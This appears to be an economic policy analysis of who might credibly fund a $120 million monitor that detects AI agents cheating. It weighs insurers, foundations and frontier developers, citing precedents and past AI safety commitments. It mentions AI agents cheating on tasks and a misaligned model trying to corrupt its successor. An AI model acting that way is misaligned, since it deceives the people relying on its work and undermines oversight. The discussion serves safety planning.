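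American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959. It crash-tests cars and publishes ratings, which give carmakers a reason to improve models that do badly. Car insurers also lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) credits this work with part of the 90% fall in American road deaths per mile over the 20th century. Roads, medicine and driving laws also improved, so the insurers' contribution is hard to measure.

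Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a catastrophic risk. In the 1950s power companies wouldn't build reactors without insurance, and insurers wouldn't offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance and made the government pay for losses above a limit. Insurers then pooled their capital in what became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those with weaknesses.

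ANI's premiums were well informed. A 1981 analysis calculated that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of operating a single reactor, while the US government's 1975 safety study had estimated once in 20,000 years. Later accident records supported the insurers' estimate.

The Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979 even though ANI already insured its operator. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation, and plant owners responded by setting up two bodies. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants, does research and spreads good practice. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. Trout describes a case in which INPO got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed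 by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%. Insurers probably deserve some of the credit, but INPO's authority depended partly on the federal regulator's power to take away an operator's licence.

In the car and nuclear cases, most of the companies that would benefit from the safety work also paid for it. Nuclear operators would lose their NEIL cover if they left INPO. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) notes that every American state except New Hampshire eventually required car insurance, so car insurers could make driving safer without worrying that drivers would stop buying policies.

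The sponsors also agreed on what they wanted to prevent. Fires, crashes and meltdowns remained expensive for decades, so results from one year were still useful in the next. Tests of AI agents go out of date much faster, so insurers would have to keep paying for new ones.

These bodies lasted partly because they required little from their sponsors. They mainly tested, inspected and rated things rather than ordering inventions years ahead, and manufacturers and plant owners paid for the safer equipment. A similar laboratory for AI monitors could run the cheating test and publish the results, which would help a good monitor sell. But the tool maker would still have to find $20 million for research first.

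### What compulsory insurance could change

Trout asks whether a law could recreate the nuclear arrangement for AI. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, but did the research before joining and without its funding.

Insurance can make people less careful because somebody else will pay for their mistakes, a problem called moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance can still reduce harm overall if customers were already taking too little care and the insurer corrects this enough to outweigh the moral hazard.

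Trout argues that frontier developers meet the first condition, mainly for catastrophic risks. A developer that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while rivals can copy much of the result. Most of the cost comes at the start, before anyone knows whether the research will work. Developers also compete for customers, who notice unreliable answers but have no easy way to reward a company for making a rare disaster less likely. And if one company caused an accident like Three Mile Island, the public might turn against the others too, so each would like its competitors to pay for preventing it.

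As evidence, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey measured researchers' opinions, which are weaker evidence than data on company spending. The argument that rivals can copy research is more convincing because it applies even to a developer that takes safety seriously.

Whether the second condition holds depends on the insurer. Trout expects the most effort from specialists and mutuals, and from insurers with a few very large customers. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. An insurer facing a large catastrophic loss also can't spend several years learning from claims what is dangerous, since the first claim might ruin it.

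Trout therefore proposes a law requiring only the leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover each, for named catastrophes that policies normally exclude. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only the developer itself. Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer much more than $500 million. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't. Either body would probably have a monopoly, so no rival could benefit from its research.

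This would make the cheating monitor much easier to afford. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars. At the same rate, five developers with $2 billion policies would together pay $600 million to $1 billion a year. If the mutual expected claims to average half of that, and the monitor reduced them by a tenth, the mutual would save $30 million to $50 million a year, enough to recover $120 million in about two and a half to four years.

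The mutual could not observe that saving directly, because most years would have no catastrophe. It would have to trust its own estimates of how much the monitor helped. But Trout says such an insurer would probably support research on methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents, and the cheating monitor is one of these methods. Trout is less hopeful about support for speculative new ways of building AI, since these would not help with the products the mutual already insured.

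Allen thinks the nuclear comparison has limits. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places, and an accident happens at one of them, whereas a fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Trout's plan would insure a few developers, as the nuclear scheme insures a few operators, but the claims could be far harder to trace and count.

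An insurance market also doesn't by itself make insurers good regulators. Allen cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on their customers' security. Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved, for example by scanning customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires. Even so, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and the monitor needs a buyer by 2030.

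A tool maker can't count on this proposal in December 2026. Congress would have to pass the law, the developers or insurers would have to set up the new body, and that body would have to decide to buy this monitor. If this took three years, the tool maker would get the contract when the research was nearly over.

### The AI insurance market in late 2026

Today's market has few of the features that made joint funding work. Specialist cover exists, but the limits are low:

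| Insurer or agent | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Cover since 2018 that pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed level |
| Armilla | Up to $25 million per customer for errors, poor performance and breaches of regulation |
| AIUC | Up to $50 million per customer, alongside a safety standard for AI agents |
| Testudo | Cover since January 2026 for lawsuits over companies' use of generative AI |

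The low policy limits matter to a tool maker because they also cap what an insurer can save. Armilla is an agent that sells policies backed by other insurers' capital. If it promised to buy the monitor, the tool maker would have a claim only on Armilla, which is much smaller than those insurers.

AIUC's standard could create demand for monitors by requiring customers to have one as a condition of cover, but the customers would pay for it.

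Established insurers are mostly moving to exclude AI losses. Standard American wording that removes generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year. State regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which relied on reporting by The Information. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own.

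In July the organisation that writes the standard policy wording said it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents. An insurer that excludes losses from agents pays nothing when an agent cheats, so it has no financial reason to buy a monitor or even require one.

Other insurers may be covering such losses without realising it. An AIUC report with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither mention nor charge for them. AIUC would benefit if companies bought separate cover, so its estimate warrants some caution. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, cites Erin Kenneally's claim that ordinary cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells risk evidence to insurers, so it too has something to gain.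 If Kenneally's figure is roughly right, insurers will need new tools, because the safeguards they already require won't help with most AI incidents.

Frontier developers would be the most useful customers for an insurer that wanted to fund safety research, but they can't buy enough cover. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, though Semafor noted that sources disagreed about the amount. If premiums were 6% to 10% of that limit, OpenAI would pay $18 million to $30 million a year, which is too little for its insurers to fund a $120 million monitor.

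Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance didn't cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic and another company have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive would set money aside for claims, but it wouldn't be an independent buyer with its own reasons to want safer AI.

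Some insurers may prefer to make their own monitors. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million*, 2026). If Harbor succeeded, it would keep the savings from its own monitor. It might license a better one from the tool maker, but it could just as easily compete with it.

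### Could charity make AI insurance larger?

One suggestion is that the OpenAI Foundation fund AI reinsurance, in which an insurer pays another institution to take on part of its losses. If a charity took on some of the AI losses, insurers could offer higher coverage limits or lower prices to companies that met a safety standard.

The objection is that cheaper insurance may mainly help companies use AI faster and with fewer safeguards. A company that held back an unreliable agent because it couldn't insure the damage might now release it. Supporters answer that the discount would go only to companies that followed the standard, so a modest amount of charitable money could improve safety at many companies.

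Which side is right depends mostly on the standard companies have to meet. The subsidy could prevent a good deal of harm if companies had to stop agents from cheating and prove that they had, but it would mostly pay for faster deployment if they only had to fill in a form about their policies. The charity would also have to charge risky companies more. Trout argues that funds such as America's oil spill fund, which collects the same tax on every barrel, do nothing to encourage companies to be careful.

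Reinsurance would also help the tool maker only indirectly, because the charity's money would pay claims. A single fault in a popular model could use up the fund in one year. A charity that wanted the monitor could avoid both problems by promising to buy it for $120 million.

### Could the tool maker raise money on an insurer's promise?

An insurer doesn't depend on annual appropriations, so it could sign a contract in 2026 that required payment in 2030. But it might stop covering AI before then. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they quickly excluded terrorism from their policies or raised prices. A large AI loss could have the same effect. An insurer that had stopped covering AI agents would have no use for a tool that monitors them, but it would still owe the money if it had signed a firm contract.

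Insurers do best on enforceability. A private company has no automatic right to cancel a contract without cause, so if an insurer backed out, a court could award the tool maker its lost profit. Regulators also make insurers hold enough capital to pay large claims, and step in when it runs low. This mainly protects policyholders, however, who would generally be paid before a supplier if an American insurer failed.

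Insurers depend on a reputation for paying what they owe, but they read contracts closely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many insurers believed their policies excluded businesses' losses from forced closures, and some had to pay after courts disagreed. A tool maker should expect an insurer to read a contract's definition of "cheating" just as closely in 2030.

The insurer would be strongly tempted to back out. Once the monitor existed, the insurer could save most of the $120 million by requiring customers to buy it. It would also worry less than a defence department about losing future suppliers, because it rarely orders inventions.

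Suppose the tool maker nevertheless got a firm contract from a large insurer. If it put the chance of an unfair adjudicator at 10% and the chance that the insurer would avoid paying at 10%, h would be 0.81, above the break-even figure of 0.73. Investors could then reasonably buy shares in the tool maker.

A bank probably wouldn't lend the firm the $20 million. With a 40% chance that the monitor worked, the firm would have only about a one in three chance of receiving the insurer's $120 million. To earn an average of 15% a year, a lender would have to collect about $108 million whenever the insurer paid, which would leave the firm's owners with $12 million. Borrowing would make more sense in 2030, after the monitor had passed its test, if the firm needed cash while it waited for the payment.

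Getting the contract is the main obstacle, because the insurer can get what it wants more cheaply by requiring monitors. Announcing that requirement might help the firm sell licences in 2031, but it wouldn't justify the firm spending $20 million before then.

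## Can philanthropic funders promise more reliably than governments?

A foundation can sign a $120 million contract without asking a legislature, and the people who sign it may well still be in charge when the monitor is ready. That probably makes a rich foundation the most credible single buyer so far. But the largest new fortunes promised to AI safety are mostly shares in AI companies, and a tool maker could not enforce the owners' plans as they have described them.

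### The 2005 case for foundations

The Center for Global Development's vaccine group argued in 2005 that a purchase commitment would be more credible if a private foundation were among its sponsors. Foundations keep the same leaders and aims for longer than governments do, and they may be less exposed to lobbying. The strongest reason is that they have large assets and cannot pass a law to cancel their debts. Congress could abolish the accounting asset that regulators had promised savings banks in the 1980s, but a foundation that changed its mind could only argue its case in court.

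An endowed foundation can also back a promise with money it keeps invested. Suppose a foundation has $2 billion, spends about $100 million a year and invests the rest. If it promises $120 million for the monitor, that money keeps earning returns until the monitor passes the test. The Center for Global Development described this as putting the same funds to work twice. The approach works as long as the foundation's promises total less than the amount it planned to keep invested anyway. To pay in 2030, the foundation would still have to cut other grants or spend more than usual, but unlike a government department, it would already own the money.

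A foundation can have steady leadership and last for decades but still close individual programmes. The Hewlett Foundation spent $160 million on cyber policy from 2014 and closed the programme in 2023, as planned. According to the Paris Peace Forum, it returned in July 2026 with $100 million over five years for emerging technology and security, including the protection of critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats. A firm hoping to sell a security tool to the first programme in 2024 would have lost its buyer, even though the foundation was still healthy. The monitor's maker therefore needs a contract that binds the whole foundation, even if its AI programme closes.

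### A promise that halved a price

The Gates Foundation has shown that large suppliers will act on a foundation's guarantee. In 2012 contraceptive implants, small rods that prevent pregnancy for several years, cost donors about $18 each. Manufacturers had little idea how many implants poor countries would order. The Gates Foundation and several partners guaranteed Bayer sales of at least 27 million of its Jadelle implants over six years, and Bayer cut the price to $8.50. Merck accepted a similar arrangement for its own implants in 2013.

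27 million implants cost about $230 million at the new price, compared with $486 million at the old one. The guarantors had to cover any shortfall in orders, but orders grew quickly once the price fell, so the guarantors' main contribution was to carry that risk.

Bayer took a much smaller risk than the monitor's maker would. Bayer's implant was already on sale, so the chance of technical success was 100%, and revenue would start in the first year. The case is good evidence that a foundation's promise can change a price, but it provides little evidence about whether such a promise can persuade a small firm to spend four years inventing something.

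A similar guarantee could still make the monitor cheaper to support. A foundation might guarantee sales of 600 yearly licences at $200,000 each, or $120 million in total. If customers bought 450, the foundation would owe $30 million for the remaining 150.

### When does a charitable promise bind?

In American law, a promise generally binds only if the other side gives or promises something in return, called consideration. Someone who promises a gift gets nothing in return, so they can usually withdraw the promise.

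Courts have sometimes stretched this rule to help charities. In 1921 Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College $5,000, payable after her death. She paid $1,000 early and then withdrew the rest. In *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank* (1927), New York's highest court made her estate pay, reasoning that the college had taken on a duty to name a scholarship fund after her when it accepted the first $1,000.

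The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise the law for judges, later went further and said that a charitable pledge should bind even without proof that anyone relied on it. Few states have adopted that rule. In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989), the top court of Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's spoken promise of $25,000 to his synagogue, which had done little more than put the money in its budget.

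These cases concern promises made to a particular charity. The tool maker is a company, and a foundation that announces billions for AI safety has promised nothing to any particular company. If a foundation had given the firm a more specific assurance, and the firm had spent $20 million because of it, the firm could try promissory estoppel, a rule under which courts enforce some promises that people have reasonably relied on. But judges can limit awards under this rule, perhaps to the firm's costs. The firm would then get $20 million, as it might after a government cancellation, instead of $120 million.

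A signed purchase contract is much stronger, because each side promises the other something. The Center for Global Development called an advance market commitment a straightforward contract and found no legal obstacle to a foundation signing one. Unlike a government, a foundation has no immunity from lawsuits and no automatic right of termination for convenience, so if it broke the contract, a court could award the firm the full price minus whatever the firm saved.

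Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* notes that American charities can legally fund for-profit companies by committing in advance to buy a product that is valuable to society. The foundation must be able to show that the purchase serves a charitable purpose and that the company's profit is incidental to it. The tool maker should insist on settling this before it starts work, because a reluctant buyer might otherwise raise legal doubts years later.

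### What the payout rules allow

US tax law divides charities into private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, and public charities. A private foundation that mainly makes grants must spend about 5% of the value of its investments on charitable purposes each year. If it spends too little, it owes a 30% tax on the shortfall.

A promise to buy the monitor can count towards the 5% minimum only once the foundation pays. The Center for Global Development pointed out that a foundation therefore couldn't use the promise to justify cutting its current grants below that minimum. A foundation with $10 billion would have to spend about $500 million in 2030, and the monitor would take up roughly a quarter of that.

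The foundation can count the money earlier through a set-aside, in which it reserves a sum for a specific project and asks the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to treat it as spent. It must apply before the end of the tax year in which it reserves the money, explain why the project needs a set-aside more than an immediate payment, and expect to pay within 60 months. If it reserved the $120 million in December 2026, it would have until December 2031 to pay, a year after the monitor is due. The IRS might object that the research will probably fail and the foundation will never pay. But the set-aside only affects when the money counts, so the foundation could sign the contract without one.

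### What the main funders have

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has the longest record in AI safety. According to the Paris Peace Forum, it had administered about $330 million of grants to reduce risks from AI by 2023. It expected to give about $40 million through its 2025 call for technical safety research, a third of what the monitor would cost. Across all causes, it has directed over $4 billion since 2014, including more than $1 billion in 2025.

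Coefficient Giving's record consists of money that grantees have already received, but it is largely an adviser to other people's foundations. Most of the money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's plans for what to recommend in later years are only intentions, so the tool maker should want a signature from whoever owns the assets, just as it would want the British ministry to sign for UK AISI.

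The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, is much richer but newer to giving. According to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), it had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, and it had given away about $41 million that year. The charity had made few grants since 2019, when OpenAI moved its work into a company. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reported that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019.

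The Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience, which means preparing society for the risks of AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported that, as of December 2025, the Foundation hadn't said how quickly it would spend the money. About six months later, Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* said only that the money would come "in the years ahead". The Foundation was then finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, so the monitor alone would have cost almost as much as all of those grants combined. The programme covers the right subject, since one of its four areas is the safety of AI models, including public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy them safely.

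The Foundation has been more reliable over short periods. In the spring of 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). It evidently found a way to raise cash, and it carried out its first large spending plan on time. But its own one-year plan is much easier to keep than a four-year promise to an outside party.

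Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), and the pledges total $112 billion, all of it in stock (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*). The law of charitable pledges does little to bind them, because they haven't promised anything to a particular charity.

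Anthropic has also put 846.8 million of its own shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Faisal valued them at roughly $74 billion in late November and considered them the most concrete part of the expected giving. The company has at least already transferred these shares, but the fund would have to sell some before it could pay a supplier. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company treats its charitable giving as a non-cash expense.

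ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes nonprofits already preparing to expand in the hope of donations. A charity that hires a few people too early can probably recover, but a tool maker that spent $20 million on the same hope might have nobody to sell to.

### When the buyer's money is AI shares

In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the last private share price. A month later, it was worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share, although the founders had not increased their pledge. Each $1 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $1.3 billion.

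A change that size wouldn't by itself stop one of these funders from buying the monitor. The monitor's $120 million price is less than 0.1% of what the OpenAI Foundation owned at the end of 2025. If OpenAI lost 90% of its value, the Foundation could still pay that price more than a hundred times over. AI shares fell sharply in October and November 2026, but Anthropic went public during the decline, and its shares were trading at $87.64 a few days later.

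The danger is greater for smaller funders and for any funder that has made many promises. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion in one AI company and has promised $800 million to various projects. If the shares fall by 40%, it has $600 million left and can pay only 75 cents for each dollar it promised. Its staff would then look for promises to drop, starting with those nobody could enforce.

In 2021, Open Philanthropy tentatively planned to give $500 million the next year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help poor people. In 2022 it reduced the figure to $350 million, partly because a fall in the stock market had shrunk its available assets. This broke no contract, but anyone who had budgeted for the original figure was 30% short.

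The timing could also be bad for the tool maker. If an AI agent caused a disaster, AI shares might collapse just as the public most needed a good monitor. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the party who owes you money is most likely to fail when you most need it to pay. The tool maker's investors might also lose money on other AI shares at the same time. A boom would instead make the funder richer while more companies needed to monitor their agents.

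The FTX Future Fund is the worst case so far. It opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. According to the Paris Peace Forum, it committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months. FTX collapsed that November when it couldn't return its customers' money. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of its promised grants. The Paris Peace Forum says grantees lost their support overnight, and that the field has so few funders that nobody is ready to replace one that withdraws.

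Even grantees who had been paid risked losing the money, because a bankrupt company's administrators can sometimes recover gifts it made before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, a research group, said it would return $1.25 million. A supplier that had delivered a product of fair value would have been better protected than a grantee. If its contract was unpaid, it could also have claimed as a creditor of whichever FTX company had signed. But FTX's creditors waited until 2025 for their first payments, and a small firm might not have survived that long.

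FTX's fund depended on the company's continued success and had no separate endowment, so its promises failed when the company did. This dependence on one company is the useful comparison for today's funders. Nobody has suggested that they have committed fraud, as FTX's founder had.

A foundation can remove most of this risk by selling some shares when it signs, buying government bonds with the proceeds and putting them in escrow. If the bonds paid 4% a year, it would need to buy about $103 million of them in 2026 to have $120 million at the end of 2030. The foundation could instead keep its shares and reserve $480 million of them, which would still cover the bill after a 75% fall.

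Funders who expect AI companies to keep growing will find it expensive to sell shares and buy bonds. If the shares doubled in four years, the foundation that bought bonds would be $86 million worse off than if it had waited to sell. Some philanthropists would prefer to keep the shares and give away more later. That may be reasonable for grants they haven't promised yet, but the tool maker shouldn't have to bear the risk that one company's shares fall.

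### Buying a test for a company you own

Even after selling $103 million of shares, the buyer would still own billions of dollars' worth of the company whose agents the monitor tests. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its Foundation owned about 26% of the company. If the monitor showed that OpenAI's agents cheated often, and the news reduced OpenAI's value by only 0.1%, the Foundation would lose about $140 million, which is more than the price of the monitor.

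Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Zaremba, who leads the AI resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI. The 2005 argument that foundations are less exposed to special interests applies poorly to the Foundation, because the company would not need to lobby it to have influence.

However, a good monitor might make OpenAI more valuable, because customers would trust its agents with more work. The Foundation's directors must also serve its charitable mission, and its staff have said they want independent institutions to evaluate models. If the monitor tests agents from several developers, OpenAI's might even score well.

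Even if all of this is true, the conflict could still affect which tools the Foundation orders. It could buy a monitor that helps customers fix problems privately and never order one that publishes a ranking. A tool maker that has an order can ask for an adjudicator with no stake in any frontier developer, but it can't do much about an order the Foundation never places.

Money from Anthropic's founders would raise the same concern about Anthropic's agents, and perhaps the opposite one about its rivals. These concerns are milder for Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but most of his fortune came from Facebook, and Coefficient Giving also advises donors with no connection to AI companies.

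### Would a tool maker believe a foundation?

A foundation's main strength as a buyer is that it can commit money far ahead. It can legally sign a ten-year contract, and an endowment can cover both the research period and the purchases that follow. But foundations usually plan over shorter periods. Hewlett's new programme runs for five years, which would just cover the monitor and one year of licences.

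A contract can give the tool maker strong protection in court if the other party owns enough assets. A contract with an adviser, or with a new charity that expects donations later, could be nearly worthless even if it were fully enforceable. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity where the donor recommends grants. The charity legally owns the money, so it has to sign the contract, and a letter of support from the donor isn't enough.

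Nobody at a foundation gets richer by refusing to pay, since the money must still go to charity, but staff may be tempted to break the promise because the money could do more good elsewhere. Suppose that in 2030 the foundation could copy the monitor for about $5 million and spend the other $115 million on cheap health programmes. At roughly $5,000 for each life saved, which is close to GiveWell's estimates for the best programmes, breaking the promise could save about 23,000 lives. A conscientious programme officer might find that much harder to ignore than a minister would find a small budget saving.

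The officer would have to weigh those lives against the loss of suppliers' trust. That loss matters most to a foundation that expects to buy again, as the Gates Foundation does in global health, and less to a funder making its first and possibly only purchase of software. A foundation also has no voters or shareholders who could punish it for breaking its word. This independence lets its leaders stick to a plan, but it also means that suppliers have to rely more on the contract.

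A firm might put the chance of an unfair adjudicator at 10% and the chance that a large, diversified foundation would avoid paying at 5%. The probability of the contract being honoured would then be about 0.86, above the monitor's break-even figure of 0.73. These are guesses, but a firm would have to be far more pessimistic to turn down such a contract.

The OpenAI Foundation could match that if it signed a contract, set aside cash or bonds, and let an independent adjudicator run the test. Without one, the firm might expect a 25% chance of an unfair decision, and the probability that the commitment is honoured would fall to about 0.71. The conflict of interest could therefore stop the project, even though the Foundation could pay the bill more than a thousand times over.

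Pathways AI has suggested that the OpenAI Foundation sign advance market commitments, using its assets to persuade other investors to invest sooner. It had in mind products of AI-driven research, for example in the biosciences, but the same contract could cover a monitoring tool. The Anthropic founders' pledge can't yet be assessed in this way, because a tool maker would first need to know which organisation will receive the shares and then get that organisation to sign.

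## Would a consortium of frontier developers keep its word?

Frontier developers are the monitor's most natural customers. They already run large numbers of AI agents on work where cheating is expensive, and they could sign a purchase contract without a legislature's approval. But they could do without the tool maker more easily than any other buyer, and they have weakened some past safety promises that became hard to keep. A group of developers would probably be a good buyer if each had signed a contract, but not if they had only made a joint pledge.

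### Why developers need a monitor, and why they might build it

Developers use their newest agents long before anyone else does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during this internal use. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs. Outsiders who test only the finished model can't check this, so the developer has to install a monitor much earlier.

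The price shouldn't deter frontier developers. Tech Policy Press put the capital spending of leading AI companies at $19 billion to $100 billion in 2025. The $120 million monitor would cost about 0.6% of the smallest of those budgets and 0.1% of the largest.

However, a company that can train a frontier model can usually build a monitor too. Anthropic already uses monitors based on its interpretability team's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would now favour safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. He was describing the team's own research, not what Anthropic might buy, but the cheating monitor would arrive about two and a half years after those 18 months end.

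Secrecy is another reason to build in-house. A good monitor may need to read an agent's private reasoning, which a developer would hesitate to show to a firm that also works for its rivals. The best reason to buy from outside is that many businesses use agents from several developers. These businesses would want one monitor for all their agents, and might not trust a developer to report its own agents' cheating.

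### Who gains and who pays

A developer may spend too little on safety even when its customers would pay for more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model to several businesses competing for customers, such as travel agencies that use it in a booking chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each business over the fee. Each business decides how much extra safety training to pay for. The chatbot's mistakes cost the businesses money but not the provider, so the provider gains from safety only by charging more for a safer model.

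The provider's training helps every business but doesn't fit any of them perfectly. In the model, n of the provider's training examples help a business only as much as n^ρ of its own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is a half, 10,000 general examples help as much as 100 specific ones. The provider's bargaining power, φ, is also between 0 and 1, and has much the same effect as the vaccine firm's share, β, in Kremer and colleagues' model. When the businesses pay by subscription and do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider does only φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times as much training as would maximise the industry's total profit. If φ and ρ are both a half, it does a quarter as much.

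The travel agencies tend to make the opposite mistake, each spending more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot helps an agency take sales from its rivals. In many cases the agencies would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but nobody arranges this because each agency bargains separately over its own fee. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety would raise investment, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

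The model leaves out catastrophic risks, rival providers and outside tool makers, so it is only indirect evidence about the cheating monitor. But the same bargaining problem could easily arise. Suppose the monitor were worth $200 million to the businesses that use a developer's agents, but the developer could recover only half of that through higher fees. The developer would refuse to pay $120 million for the monitor, even though it was worth more than that to those businesses.

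Sharing the price would help, but each developer would like the others to pay. Suppose the monitor costs $120 million and five developers each expect a benefit of $40 million from it. If all five split the price, each pays $24 million and comes out $16 million ahead. If one drops out, the other four pay $30 million each and still come out ahead, while the one that left may get much of the benefit without paying. If two drop out, the remaining three pay $40 million each and only break even.

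The developers could deal with this by signing a contract that took effect only once all five had joined, and by charging outsiders more for a licence. Outsiders would still benefit from any methods the tool maker published and from the lower risk of an accident.

The developers may also disagree about what the monitor should reveal. The company whose agents cheat most would rather keep the results private, while the company with the best score would probably want to advertise it. If every member had to agree, the consortium might settle on a tool that showed each developer only its own results.

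### How earlier promises turned out

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and sharing information about risks. PBS noted at the time that some called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators and gave each company one point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

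The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The 53% average should not be read as the probability that a company will keep its word, because companies scored zero for anything they had done but not published, and they might reasonably keep security measures private. Some indicators were also very easy to meet. For example, one required only that the company advance AI safety research, which any frontier developer with a safety team could claim to do. The most useful result for the tool maker is that the six highest scorers, with at least 60% each, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body most likely to organise a joint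 purchase.

Wang and colleagues partly blamed the wording of the commitments, which was often so vague that it was unclear what would count as keeping them. They recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the company and let the public check the results. A purchase contract with a price, a date and a test would meet most of these recommendations.

OpenAI made a more precise promise in July 2023. It said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later the team's two leaders left and OpenAI broke the team up. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In May 2024 the magazine *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20%.

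OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI had given no yearly schedule, so it could also have argued that it had three years left to keep the promise. The team had no contract, and outsiders could not measure what it received. A tool maker in the same position would have spent a quarter of its research budget before learning that the buyer's priorities had changed.

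Developers have also loosened their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change, make sure it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead.

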